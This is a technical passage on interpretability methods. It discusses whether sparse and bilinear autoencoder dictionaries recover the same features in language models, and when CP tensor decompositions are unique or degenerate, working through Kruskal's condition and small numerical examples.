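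A test of PolySAE would therefore have to isolate the effect of products between latents, first on the fit to the activations and then in the model itself. To test the fit, one could train three versions on the same data: the full PolySAE, one with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero, and one that keeps each latent's own squares and cubes but drops the products between latents. If the activations contain interactions, the full version should have the lowest error on new texts, especially on tokens where a strongly interacting pair of latents is active.

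To test whether the model uses the interaction, one could subtract from the real activation on the word "Starbucks" the exact vector that the product of "star" and "coffee" adds to the reconstruction, leaving the contributions of the two separate latents in place. If it does, the model should become less likely to continue as if the text were about the company. Subtracting an unrelated pair's product vector, scaled to the same length, should have less effect, and adding the "star" and "coffee" product vector to texts about stars and coffee should make continuations about the company more likely. Testing every combination of the two latents, present or absent, would also show how much of their joint effect the later layers produce without the product vector.

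## Do differently constrained dictionaries find the same features?

KronSAE and PolySAE build in different assumptions about how features combine, and a good fit with either is weak evidence that its assumption is true of the model. Comparing dictionaries provides another kind of evidence. If activations have definite parts, dictionaries with different starting weights, sizes and constraints should find the same ones. If the parts change whenever the constraint does, they probably come from the constraint. Chemists use a similar check when they fit a model separately to two halves of their data.

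### Changing only the random seed

The smallest change is to the random seed, which sets a dictionary's initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first had to match the latents in one SAE to those in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one to one so that the average cosine similarity between partners is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the atoms, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure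 was 30%.

These low figures do not rule out a definite set of features, because each SAE might learn a different part of a long list. Some unshared latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine of only 0.10, responds to fragments of longer words. But if the list is finite, training more SAEs should eventually uncover everything on it. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fits the decline in this share as seeds are added levels off above zero, but nine seeds are too few to be sure that the share itself does.

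Whether dictionaries find the same features also depends on how much data they were trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was already close to the reference on reconstruction and single-latent probing, so a good score on either doesn't show that another dictionary would learn the same features.

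More data may not make dictionaries converge on the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data do converge if certain conditions hold, one of which is that all the best dictionaries have the same features. If two different dictionaries minimise the training objective equally well, no amount of text will be enough to choose between them.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds in SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of their latents than in TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the sum penalty, trained on GPT-2, had found that over 90% of latents were shared. But comparing seeds only tests agreement between dictionaries with the same constraint. In the example with nine colours and nine shapes, the sum penalty favours combinations however many elements are active, so SAEs trained with it could agree on the combinations even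 if the model uses colours and shapes separately.

Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why another group could match latents between adjacent layers so well.

### Missing features and recombined ones

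Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are indivisible. They tested completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error, a method called "stitching".

Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. Inserting such latents into the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, so they carried information it had missed. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. The other latents mostly overlapped with those already in the smaller SAE, and inserting them increased the error unless the researchers also removed the latents they replaced. Some replaced several latents. For example, a "blue square" latent might replace separate latents for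 "blue" and "square".

Two dictionaries can therefore disagree because one lacks a feature or because they divide the same information differently. Only the second kind bears on whether a model uses parts or combinations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

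Some evidence suggests that much of the disagreement between seeds is of the second kind. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and co-workers, who found that the latents that change from seed to seed lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* explains how this could happen with curved structures such as the circle of weekdays. An SAE can represent the circle with a few atoms that span its plane, or with many atoms that each cover a short arc. In either case there are many ways to choose the atoms, so two SAEs could have no atoms in common and still represent the same circle.

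The paper also reports that moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changes the language model's predictions smoothly. Here the model seems to use the circle, even though no particular set of atoms is the right one.

### Rebuilding products

Comparing the spaces that two ordinary SAE dictionaries span is uninformative because Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and 32,768 atoms will normally span all of them. Bilinear autoencoders allow a more useful comparison because they work in a much larger space. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained them to reconstruct the products of an activation's entries instead of the entries. For an activation (x₁, x₂), the products are x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².

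In the basic design, each latent is the product of two weighted sums of the entries, (l · x)(r · x). This is also a weighted sum of the products in X, the list of all products. If the matrix B has one row of these weights per latent, the latents are z = BX. The decoder uses the same weights in reverse:

X̂ = BᵀBX

An activation with 1,024 entries has 524,800 distinct products, too many to write out for every token. Computing the squared error doesn't require them, because it equals zᵀKz − 2zᵀz + (x · x)², where K = BBᵀ holds the inner products between the rows of B.

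Products make some categories easy to detect. Suppose x₁ is positive for red and negative for blue, and x₂ is positive for a square and negative for a circle. Then x₁x₂ is positive for red squares and blue circles and negative for red circles and blue squares, a distinction that no single ReLU latent can make. But x and −x have the same products, so if x₁ and x₂ are always +1 or −1, no bilinear latent can tell a red square from a blue circle.

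Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compared three versions on Qwen 3.5, using a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The versions differ in how freely a latent can mix products from a shared pool:

| Version | Mixing allowed | What one latent can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One product per latent | How far the activation extends along a direction, regardless of sign |
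| Composite | 0.1% of the mixing weights may be nonzero, or about 16 products per latent on average | A few directions together, such as the plane of a circle |
| Quadratic | Unrestricted | Any weighted sum of the products in the pool |

The composite version is a factorized dictionary because its latents are low-rank combinations of shared parts. In every layer tested, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic version had the highest. Dooms and colleagues take this as evidence that composites capture structure that atomic latents miss. But each version can represent everything the more constrained versions can, so we would expect this ranking on almost any data.

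### One plane, two sets of axes

Dooms and Gauderis measured agreement both between whole dictionaries and between individual latents. The two measures can give different results. For example, suppose one dictionary has the latents x₁² and x₂², and another has (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2. In the plane with axes x₁² and x₂², the first dictionary's latents point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

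For the activation (3, 1), the squares are 9 and 1. The first dictionary's latents are 9 and 1, and the second's are 7.07 and 5.66. The second dictionary's latents contribute (5, 5) and (4, −4), which add up to (9, 1), so both dictionaries rebuild the squares exactly.

The global measure compares A = BᵀB, the map from the original products to the rebuilt ones:

similarity(A, A′) = 2 trace(AᵀA′) / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

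Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. In the example, both maps leave every point in the plane unchanged, so the similarity is 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) = 1. A dictionary that kept x₁² and x₁x₂ would span a different plane and score 0.5 against either of the original two.

The per-latent measure pairs the latents with the Hungarian algorithm and computes how much of the total similarity belongs to the pairs. All four cosines between the two dictionaries are 0.71 or −0.71. The square root of the summed squared cosines is 1 for the two matched pairs and 1.41 for all four, so the score is 1/1.41, or 0.71. The score is below 1 only because the two dictionaries use different axes.

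Real bilinear autoencoders show the same pattern. In the 2025 experiments, dictionaries of the basic design had a global similarity of over 99% when only the seed differed and about 98% when they had similar sparsity. Two random subspaces of that size would score about 3%. Global similarity was considerably lower between the densest and sparsest dictionaries. The per-latent scores were only 0.5 to 0.6.

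Those per-latent scores are less bad than they look. The latents within a dictionary overlap, so even a dictionary compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8. The measure is also strict. If two latents are each the square of a single weighted sum, their similarity is the square of the cosine between their directions, so a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.71, which Paulo and Belrose would count as a match.

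In the 2026 experiments, individual latents agreed by 15 to 50% between dictionaries that differed only in their sparsity penalty. The subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when sparsity was similar. Individual agreement was even lower between the atomic, composite and quadratic versions, but subspace agreement stayed high.

These newer figures are uncertain for two reasons. First, the paper prints the global formula with K in place of BᵀB. If the researchers computed it that way, any two dictionaries whose latents are nearly perpendicular and equally long would score close to 1, even if they had nothing in common. The 2025 formula doesn't have this problem. Second, the researchers trained the dictionaries on only about 8 million tokens, and the results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that individual latents might agree more after longer training.

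Still, the high global agreement in 2025 is good evidence that the shared subspace comes from the activations, though it is not evidence about the axes within that subspace. With unrestricted mixing and no sparsity penalty, training a bilinear autoencoder is close to a principal component analysis of the products. The data then determine the best subspace, but any rotation of the latents within it fits equally well. The constraint, the penalty or the starting weights must therefore pick out the particular latents.

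### Low rank on request

Dooms and colleagues also examined how many directions each latent depends on. They used the eigenvalues of its weights, which show how much each direction contributes. In layer 18, five directions captured most composite latents well, but most quadratic latents depended on the full range of directions. The researchers conclude that low-dimensional structure "does not emerge unless explicitly required".

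The constraint alone explains much of this difference. A latent made from 16 products can depend on at most 32 of the 1,024 directions, whatever the activations are. The further drop from 32 to about five could be due to the activations, or to unequal mixing weights and some latents receiving fewer products than others. Training the composite version on random activations with the same covariance would help distinguish these explanations.

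The quadratic result is just as ambiguous. In the example with two dictionaries, x₁² depends on one direction and x₁² + x₂² depends on two, although both belong to the same plane. The number of directions therefore depends on which latents are chosen, not on the subspace they share. Even if a model used x₁² and x₂² separately, nothing in an unrestricted dictionary would favor them over their sum and difference. So high-rank latents are not evidence that the model lacks low-dimensional features.

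### Does there have to be a true decomposition?

Based on their results, Dooms and colleagues argue that if different dictionaries recover the same structure, finding the true decomposition matters less than finding an interpretable one with competitive reconstruction. They cite Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, for this view.

Dooms and Gauderis point out that people who work with linear models rarely insist on matching their bases, because their tools give the same answer in any basis. Bilinear latents behave similarly, since any mixture of them is another weighted sum of products that can be analysed in the same way. There is therefore a good case for choosing the composite version because its latents are easier to examine. One of them, for instance, places uses of the word "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking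 and alcohol.

A related argument comes from the reader of the Apollo Research post who called the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" moot. Suppose a later neuron multiplies the number for red by 2. An analyst with a parts dictionary attributes an effect of 2 to "red", while one with a combinations dictionary attributes 2 to "red square", 2 to "red circle" and nothing to the blue shapes. Since every red object is a square or a circle, the second analyst can work out the first one's answer.

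This is less straightforward when later layers respond nonlinearly. The neuron in the earlier example fires only when red and square are both present. If the analyst describes the input in terms of combinations, the neuron responds only to "red square". If the analyst uses parts instead, removing either red or square silences the neuron, so each part appears responsible for the whole effect. The analyst can fix this by recording an interaction between the two. The description in terms of parts then loses no information, but the one in terms of combinations is simpler.

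The larger problem is that both arguments would equally justify reading individual neurons, as researchers at Apollo Research said of similar defences. If having the same span or the same information were enough, a dictionary would be unnecessary.

Supporters can correctly reply that neurons are hard to interpret, but their case then rests entirely on interpretability, and the usual measures of it are unreliable. Ghosh and colleagues found that in several settings, automated interpretability scores were higher for SAEs trained on less data, even though less data made features less reproducible. Choosing the most interpretable of several equally accurate dictionaries could therefore mean choosing one whose features another training run would not find.

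The rotation test by Ma and colleagues showed that the choice of axes also matters for the model's later layers. Two dictionaries that fit the activations equally well can therefore differ in how simply they explain what the model does next.

The choice of axes doesn't matter for some purposes. For example, a researcher who wants to delete everything in the weekday plane can use any axes that span it. But if no decomposition is the true one, a factorized dictionary can't have discovered the model's parts, because dividing a model into parts means choosing axes.

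Dooms and colleagues have not tested whether Qwen uses their latents. They name causal ablation, which means removing latents and observing the effect, as the most fruitful next step. Ablation is harder here than with an ordinary SAE because the products of an activation's coordinates can't be changed independently. For example, the activation (3, 1) has the products x₁² = 9, x₁x₂ = 3 and x₂² = 1. Setting only x₁² to zero is impossible, because x₁ would then be zero and x₁x₂ could not be 3. Researchers have to edit the activation itself, for example by removing the directions a latent depends on. That means removing about five directions for a typical composite latent, but most of the activation for a typical quadratic one.

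## When is a multiway factorization the only one that fits?

The bilinear autoencoders that Dooms and Gauderis trained learned the same subspace but different axes within it. Factorizations of two-way tables always have this ambiguity unless the method adds further requirements, but factorizations of arrays with three or more modes usually don't. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved that a certain condition guarantees that only one CP decomposition fits an array exactly. The condition applies to few of the arrays that a language model produces, and a decomposition can meet it for reasons unrelated to the network.

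### Why a table can be rotated

In *Khatri-Rao Products and Conditions for the Uniqueness of PARAFAC Solutions*, Bush (2006) describes a shopper who rates several breads for texture, taste, density and other attributes. Two researchers could decompose the ratings equally well yet disagree completely about which underlying characteristics explain the shopper's choices.

The same thing happens with coloured shapes. In the example that introduced CP, the first neuron had this table:

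| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| red | 3 | 1 |
| blue | 6 | 7 |

The table equals (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 1) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 5), where the first vector in each product gives the colour loadings. It also equals (1, 1) ⊗ (3, 1) + (0, 1) ⊗ (3, 6). Blue loads twice as strongly as red on the first component in the first version, but equally in the second.

A two-way factorization has the form X = AB′, where the columns of A and B are the loadings for the first and second modes. For any invertible matrix T, the product (AT)(T⁻¹B′) also equals X, so AT fits exactly as well as A. Matrix methods therefore need an added rule to return a single answer. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, point out that the singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal component analysis, is unique only because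 it requires its components to be at right angles.

### The same components at different strengths

In the example, the second neuron's table had the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). The first factorization can produce this table from the same two outer products by giving them weights of 2 and 0. The second factorization can't, because its first outer product needs a weight of 2 to match the red row, and its second then needs a weight of 2 to give 12 for the blue square. With those weights, the blue circle is 14 instead of 4.

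*Uniqueness Proof for a Family of Models* (Harshman and Lundy, 1996) traces this idea to the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who proposed a principle of "parallel proportional profiles" in 1944. If a component is the same in several situations, its loadings should keep their proportions while its overall strength varies. For the breads, this means asking several shoppers who care about the same characteristics to different degrees.

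A short calculation shows why this fixes the axes. Suppose two slices of an array are X₁ = AD₁B′ and X₂ = AD₂B′, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of component strengths. If all the matrices are invertible, then

X₂X₁⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors of X₂X₁⁻¹, which are the directions that this matrix only stretches or shrinks. The matrix scales each column by the ratio of that component's strengths in the two slices. For the two neurons, the matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (4, 0). It turns (1, 2) into (2, 4) and (0, 1) into (0, 0), so the colour loadings are (1, 2) and (0, 1), with ratios of 2 and 0. If the ratios differ, no other directions are eigenvectors. If two ratios are equal, any mixture of the two columns is also an eigenvector, so those columns can again be rotated.

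*The Problem and Nature of Degenerate Solutions or Decompositions of 3-way Arrays* (Harshman, 2004) explains geometrically why Tucker loadings are not unique. In CP, the axes only stretch or shrink from slice to slice, whereas Tucker also lets them turn.

### Kruskal's condition

The eigenvector calculation needs linearly independent loadings in two of the modes. Kruskal's theorem relaxes this requirement by using the k-rank, the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a k-rank of 2. If (0, 2) replaces the third column, the ordinary rank is still 2, but the k-rank falls to 1 because two columns are now parallel.

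A CP decomposition with R components and loading matrices A, B and C is unique if

k(A) + k(B) + k(C) ≥ 2R + 2

For N modes, the right-hand side becomes 2R + N − 1. "Unique" here ignores the order of the components and the scale of individual loading vectors, since doubling one vector in a component and halving another leaves their product unchanged. The two-neuron example just meets the required sum of 6, because its k-ranks are 2 + 2 + 2. With three components, the required sum is 8, so the loadings in one mode can all lie in a plane, giving 2 + 3 + 3. Kruskal's proof is hard to follow, and *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Rhodes, 2009) gives a shorter one.

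Zhou, Iacovides and colleagues (2025) work through a three-component example in *Understanding the Rank of Tensor Networks via an Intuitive Example-Driven Approach*. They start with tones at 20, 40 and 41 hertz, each in its own channel, and arrange the recording as a frequency × time × channel array. In an idealised version, each tone has a loading of 1 on its own frequency and its own channel, and loadings of (1, 1, 1) on three points in time. The k-ranks for frequency, time and channel are 3, 1 and 3, which add up to 7, one short of the required 8.

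Fitting three components to the full recording gave a different set on every run, with the tones mixed together. In the idealised version, every time slice is the same table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and this table can be split in more than one way. For the first two tones, it equals (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), but it also equals ½(1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) + ½(1, −1) ⊗ (1, −1). In the second sum, each component contains both tones in both channels.

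Zhou and colleagues then added time samples that made the three time profiles linearly independent. This raised the sum of the k-ranks to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and each component contained a single tone. Made-up samples would satisfy the condition as well as recorded ones, so the analyst needs to know where the extra variation came from.

Their formula uses ordinary rank where Kruskal's theorem needs k-rank, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose the tones at 20 and 40 hertz rise and fall together while the one at 41 hertz does not. The ordinary ranks are 3, 2 and 3, which add up to the 8 that the theorem requires for three components. But the k-rank of the time loadings is only 1, and the first two tones can still be mixed. Parallel loadings in any mode always have this effect, because the two components' loadings in the other modes can be recombined without changing the fit.

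### Unique without meeting the condition

For many years, researchers suspected that a decomposition with more than one component is unique only if it meets Kruskal's condition. *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* (ten Berge and Sidiropoulos, 2002) proved that the condition is necessary for three components, as was already known for two, but not necessary for four or more.

Their counterexample has k-ranks of 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8, while the condition requires 10. In the first two modes, the first three components have loadings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The decomposition is unique if the fourth component has loadings such as (1, 1, 0) in one mode and (1, 0, 1) in the other, but there are infinitely many alternatives if it has (1, 1, 0) in both.

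Looking at three components at a time explains the difference. In the failing case, the first, second and fourth components lie in the same plane in both modes. Their k-ranks sum to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, but Kruskal's condition requires 8 for three components. In the successful case, no set of three components has this problem. A decomposition with four or more components can therefore fail Kruskal's condition and still be unique. Bush later found that the condition is not necessary in general even when each matrix's k-rank equals its rank.

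Kruskal's k-rank threshold cannot be lowered. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) cites Derksen's result that some decompositions missing the threshold by one are not unique. The paper instead replaces the k-rank requirement with one based on ordinary ranks, which covers more cases.

### Random loadings, and noise

Uniqueness results can also go further if they only need to hold for almost all loadings. *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) defines a CP model as generically unique if randomly drawn loadings have zero probability of giving an ambiguous decomposition.

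Counting unknowns gives an upper limit on the number of components a unique decomposition can have. In an array of size a × b × c, each component has a + b + c − 2 free numbers after removing the arbitrary scales. When the components together have more free numbers than the array has entries, infinitely many decompositions fit. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, prove a uniqueness theorem that applies below this limit. For a 768 × 768 × 768 array, Kruskal's condition covers up to 1,151 components and their theorem covers up to 65,536, while counting rules out uniqueness above 196,778.

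A factorization may not be unique even when it has fewer free numbers than the array has entries. Six components of a 4 × 4 × 4 array have 60 free numbers and the array has 64 entries, but Chiantini and Ottaviani prove that an array built from six components generally has exactly two such decompositions.

Even a unique decomposition may be impractical to find. For n × n × n arrays, *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) gives an efficient method that works for almost all loadings with up to nearly 2n components when n is large, compared with the previous record of 4n/3. But decompositions are generically unique with far more components, up to a fixed fraction of n².

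All these theorems assume that the array is known exactly. Bhaskara and colleagues proved a version of Kruskal's theorem that tolerates noise. They replace the k-rank with a robust k-rank, which counts k columns as independent only if their smallest singular value is at least 1/τ for a chosen number τ. Under the ordinary k-rank, two unit vectors count as independent whether they are 60 degrees apart or one degree apart. Their smallest singular value is 0.71 at 60 degrees but 0.012 at one degree, so under the robust k-rank the closer pair counts as independent only if τ is above 80.

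If the robust k-ranks add up to at least 2R + 2, every decomposition that comes close enough to the array has loadings close to the true ones. How close it must come depends only polynomially on the number of components, the size of the array and τ. Earlier proofs accumulated errors at every step and would have required exponentially small noise. The theorem also assumes that the loadings are bounded, because otherwise very large components could nearly cancel each other. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) proves a related result, that an array meeting Kruskal's condition cannot be approximated arbitrarily closely with fewer components.

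### One layer has no third mode

An ordinary SAE factorizes a table of tokens by dimensions. If the rows of Z hold the latents for each token and the rows of D are the atoms, the reconstruction is ZD, and (ZT)(T⁻¹D) gives the same reconstruction for any invertible T. Without a third mode to rule out these alternatives, the SAE has to rely on sparsity, which helps because most choices of T turn a few active latents into many. Sparsity can single out one set of axes, but which set depends on how the SAE measures sparsity, as the example with nine colours and nine shapes showed.

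An analyst can create a third mode from one layer's activations by averaging the products xᵢxⱼxₖ over many tokens. Kothari and colleagues note that researchers use such arrays to fit statistical models with hidden variables. If the activations have a mean of zero and the latents are independent and skewed, each atom contributes one component to the average. With 768 dimensions, Kruskal's condition would then cover up to 1,151 atoms. But this method assumes independence instead of sparsity, and colour latents violate that assumption whenever an object that is red can't also be blue.

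Folding each activation into a grid is worse, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. A 768-entry activation fits into a 24 × 32 grid, which turns the table into a three-way array, and Kruskal's condition could then cover 54 components. But shuffling the entries before folding would generally give different components, even though the network had not changed.

### Twelve layers as a third mode

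GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, so recording all its layers gives an array of tokens × dimensions × layers. A CP component then has a strength for each token, one direction that all the layers share and a strength for each layer. In the best case, the token loadings are linearly independent and have a k-rank of R. The other k-ranks can't exceed 768 and 12, so the condition becomes

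R + 768 + 12 ≥ 2R + 2

and R can be at most 778. This is only ten more than the number of dimensions, and the PolySAE dictionary for the same model has 16,384 latents. Checking the condition directly would also be hopeless. To confirm that 778 directions have a k-rank of 768, one would have to test about 2 × 10²² subsets.

The generic results allow more components. A bound by De Lathauwer, which Chiantini and Ottaviani quote, covers 6,235 components if there are at least that many tokens. For arrays with one very long mode, Chiantini and Ottaviani give the exact limit as (a − 1)(b − 1), where a and b are the sizes of the shorter modes. Here the limit is 11 × 767 = 8,437 components, about half the size of the PolySAE dictionary. *Refined methods for the identifiability of tensors* (2013) treats the same situation for arrays with more modes.

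These higher limits assume that the loadings behave like random ones, which is doubtful for layers. If two features appear in layer 3 and keep the same strength until the last layer, their layer loadings are parallel, and adding more tokens will not separate them. The relative strengths of features have to change across layers, just as the shoppers have to disagree about what matters in bread.

The multiway model may also have the wrong form, because a feature may point in different directions in different layers. A crosscoder allows for this by learning a separate atom for each layer. But it joins the 12 activations into one vector with 9,216 entries, so it fits a two-way table again and has to rely on sparsity.

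Harshman and Lundy studied an intermediate model, in which a component in one mode can combine with every component in another through a fixed table of interactions, while the strengths of the components vary across the third mode. They proved that this model can also be unique, but their proof needs many more slices, at least nine with two components in each mode and 36 with three. They suspect that some of their conditions are stricter than necessary. Under the current proof, 12 layers would be enough for two interacting components in each mode but not for three.

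### Designed inputs don't solve the problem

Researchers can also create a third mode by varying the inputs systematically, as in the colour × shape × neuron array used to introduce CP. But more than one CP factorization fits the kind of code that the transformers trained on synthetic data learned.

In the toy factored representation, a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). Here are two ways to build all four activations from three components:

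| Fit | Colours | Shapes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | both | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| A | blue | both | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| A | both | circle | (0, 0, −1, 1) |
| B | both | square | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| B | both | circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| B | blue | both | (−1, 1, 0, 0) |

Fit A is the odd three-atom dictionary from the first discussion of uniqueness. Its k-ranks are 2 for colour, 1 for shape and 3 for direction. They add up to 6, but three components need 8. The k-rank for shape is only 1 because two components are each equally strong for squares and circles. In an additive code, changing the shape does not change colour's contribution, so the profiles have no varying proportions to compare.

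Using more colours and shapes doesn't help, because the colour components still have parallel shape loadings. The joint representation has a similar problem, since "red square" and "red circle" have the same colour loading. The subtraction test can still distinguish the two formats, because it compares activations directly and doesn't require a unique set of components.

### PolySAE passes by construction

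PolySAE's quadratic term is a three-way array with 64 components. Kruskal's condition requires the k-ranks to add up to at least 2 × 64 + 2 = 130.

Both latent modes use the same 64 columns of U, which training keeps orthonormal and therefore linearly independent, so each mode has a k-rank of 64. Together they contribute 128 of the required 130, so the output directions in C₂ need a k-rank of only 2, meaning that none is zero and no two are parallel. Random directions in 768 dimensions would almost certainly meet this requirement.

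The cubic term passes even more easily. It has four modes, so its 64 components need a total of 131, and the three copies of U alone supply 192.

An untrained PolySAE, or one trained on noise, would therefore also pass. The theorem also takes the array as given. It guarantees that the learned interactions have only one decomposition into 64 components, but it doesn't show that the activations determine those interactions. Another training run could learn a different array whose decomposition is also unique.

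The orthonormality constraint leaves a rotational ambiguity in the additive part of the decoder, although Koromilas and colleagues justify the constraint by writing that it "removes rotational ambiguity". Rotating a set of orthonormal columns gives another orthonormal set, and the matching rotation of C₁ leaves every atom unchanged, so the ambiguity is harmless in practice. The quadratic and cubic terms fix the 64 columns they use, but the other 704 can still rotate among themselves.

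Their experiments also suggest that the activations don't require the constraint. On GPT-2 Small, adding it raised the reconstruction error slightly, from 0.53 to 0.55, and the mean probing score from 75.0 to 77.9. The higher score may be a good reason to keep the constraint, but it doesn't show that the 64 components are parts of GPT-2.

### Unique for the wrong reason

Harshman, who developed PARAFAC, warned that uniqueness has scientific meaning only if the form of the model is appropriate and the uniqueness comes from "deep (low rank) latent structure" in the data, not from noise. The components therefore need to vary independently enough before any noise is added.

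The two-neuron example shows how noise can produce uniqueness. Suppose neuron 2 doubles every entry of neuron 1, so its rows are (6, 2) and (12, 14). The two components then have parallel neuron loadings, and any rotation fits. If a measurement error raises the red-square entry on neuron 2 from 6 to 6.1, the array meets Kruskal's condition, and the eigenvector calculation gives the colour loadings (1, 0) and (1, 7). If the same error affects the red-circle entry instead, the loadings are (1, 0) and (1, 2).

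Each answer is the only exact fit to its array, and making the error a hundred times smaller would not change either answer. The robust version of the condition is more useful here. With the red-square error, the neuron loadings of the two components are only about half a degree apart, so they count as independent only if τ is very large.

A wrong model can also have a unique best fit without any noise. Suppose a neuron adds 0 for red or 1 for blue to 1 for a square or 2 for a circle:

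| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 2 |
| blue | 2 | 3 |

An analyst who assumes that colour and shape multiply would fit a single outer product. A single component cannot be rotated, so the best fit is unique apart from scale. The fit has rows (1.17, 1.89) and (1.89, 3.07) and accounts for 99.7% of the sum of squares, even though the neuron does not multiply colour and shape. The analyst could detect the mistake by subtracting the rows of the neuron's actual responses, where blue minus red is exactly 1 for both shapes.

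## What does it mean when the components of a fit cancel each other?

The neuron in the last example adds the effects of colour and shape, so its responses have the rows (1, 2) and (2, 3). Suppose the analyst also records a second neuron, which responds with 1 to every image, and fits two CP components to the pair. Let a be the colour effect (0 for red, 1 for blue) and b the shape effect (1 for a square, 2 for a circle). Two large products can then imitate the sum on the first neuron:

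n(1 + a/n)(1 + b/n) − n = a + b + ab/n

The error, ab/n, shrinks as n grows. For a blue circle, the correct response is 3. With n = 10, the components contribute 13.2 and −10, which sum to 3.2. With n = 100, they contribute 103.02 and −100, which sum to 3.02. On the second neuron, the first component contributes (1 + a/n)(1 + b/n), which approaches 1, and the other contributes nothing.

A fit is degenerate when its components grow, become nearly parallel with opposite signs and almost cancel, while the fit keeps improving. This matters for factorized dictionaries because the transformers trained on synthetic data stored their factors as sums.

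### An error that approaches zero but never reaches it

The standard example has the same form but uses two vectors x and y that have length one and are at right angles. The array is

A = x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x

and its two-component approximation is

Aₙ = n(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n) − n x⊗x⊗x

Multiplying out the first product gives n x⊗x⊗x, the three terms of A, and terms that shrink as n grows. The second component cancels n x⊗x⊗x, so the remaining error is the sum of the shrinking terms. Its length is √(3/n² + 1/n⁴), while A has length 1.73.

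| n | Lengths of the two components | Cosine between them | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 and 10 | −0.985 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 100 and 100 | −0.99985 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | −0.9999985 | 0.0017 |

With x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), the array describes two neurons. Neuron 1 responds with 1 to red circles and blue squares, and neuron 2 responds with 1 to red squares. At n = 10, each component assigns about 10 or −10 to red squares on neuron 1, where the true response is zero. The largest numbers in the fit therefore do not correspond to any response of the neurons.

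No two components fit this array exactly. In the eigenvector calculation for CP, neuron 2's table times the inverse of neuron 1's has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). That matrix has only one eigenvector direction, (1, 0), and an exact fit would need two. The error can get as close to zero as we like but never reach it, so there is no best two-component fit.

CP has no best fit to the array with two components. Three components fit it exactly, without large numbers, but two of the three have the same colour loading, so Kruskal's condition fails and the analyst can mix those two in infinitely many ways without changing the fit. The same is true of the neuron that adds colour and shape.

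### How common is a missing best fit?

The problem is widespread, according to de Silva and Lim's *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*. They prove that for every r from 2 up to the length of the shortest mode, some arrays with three or more modes have no best fit with r components. For an array of tokens × 768 dimensions × 12 layers, that covers fits with 2 to 12 components. Measuring the error with a different norm doesn't help, because a sequence that converges under one norm converges under all of them.

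A three-way array with random entries has a nonzero chance of having no best two-component fit, because such arrays have positive volume among arrays of any given size. A 2 × 2 × 2 array that needs three components for an exact fit never has a best fit with two. A best fit always exists if the model has only one component, if the data form an ordinary two-way table, or if the model is a Tucker model of fixed size.

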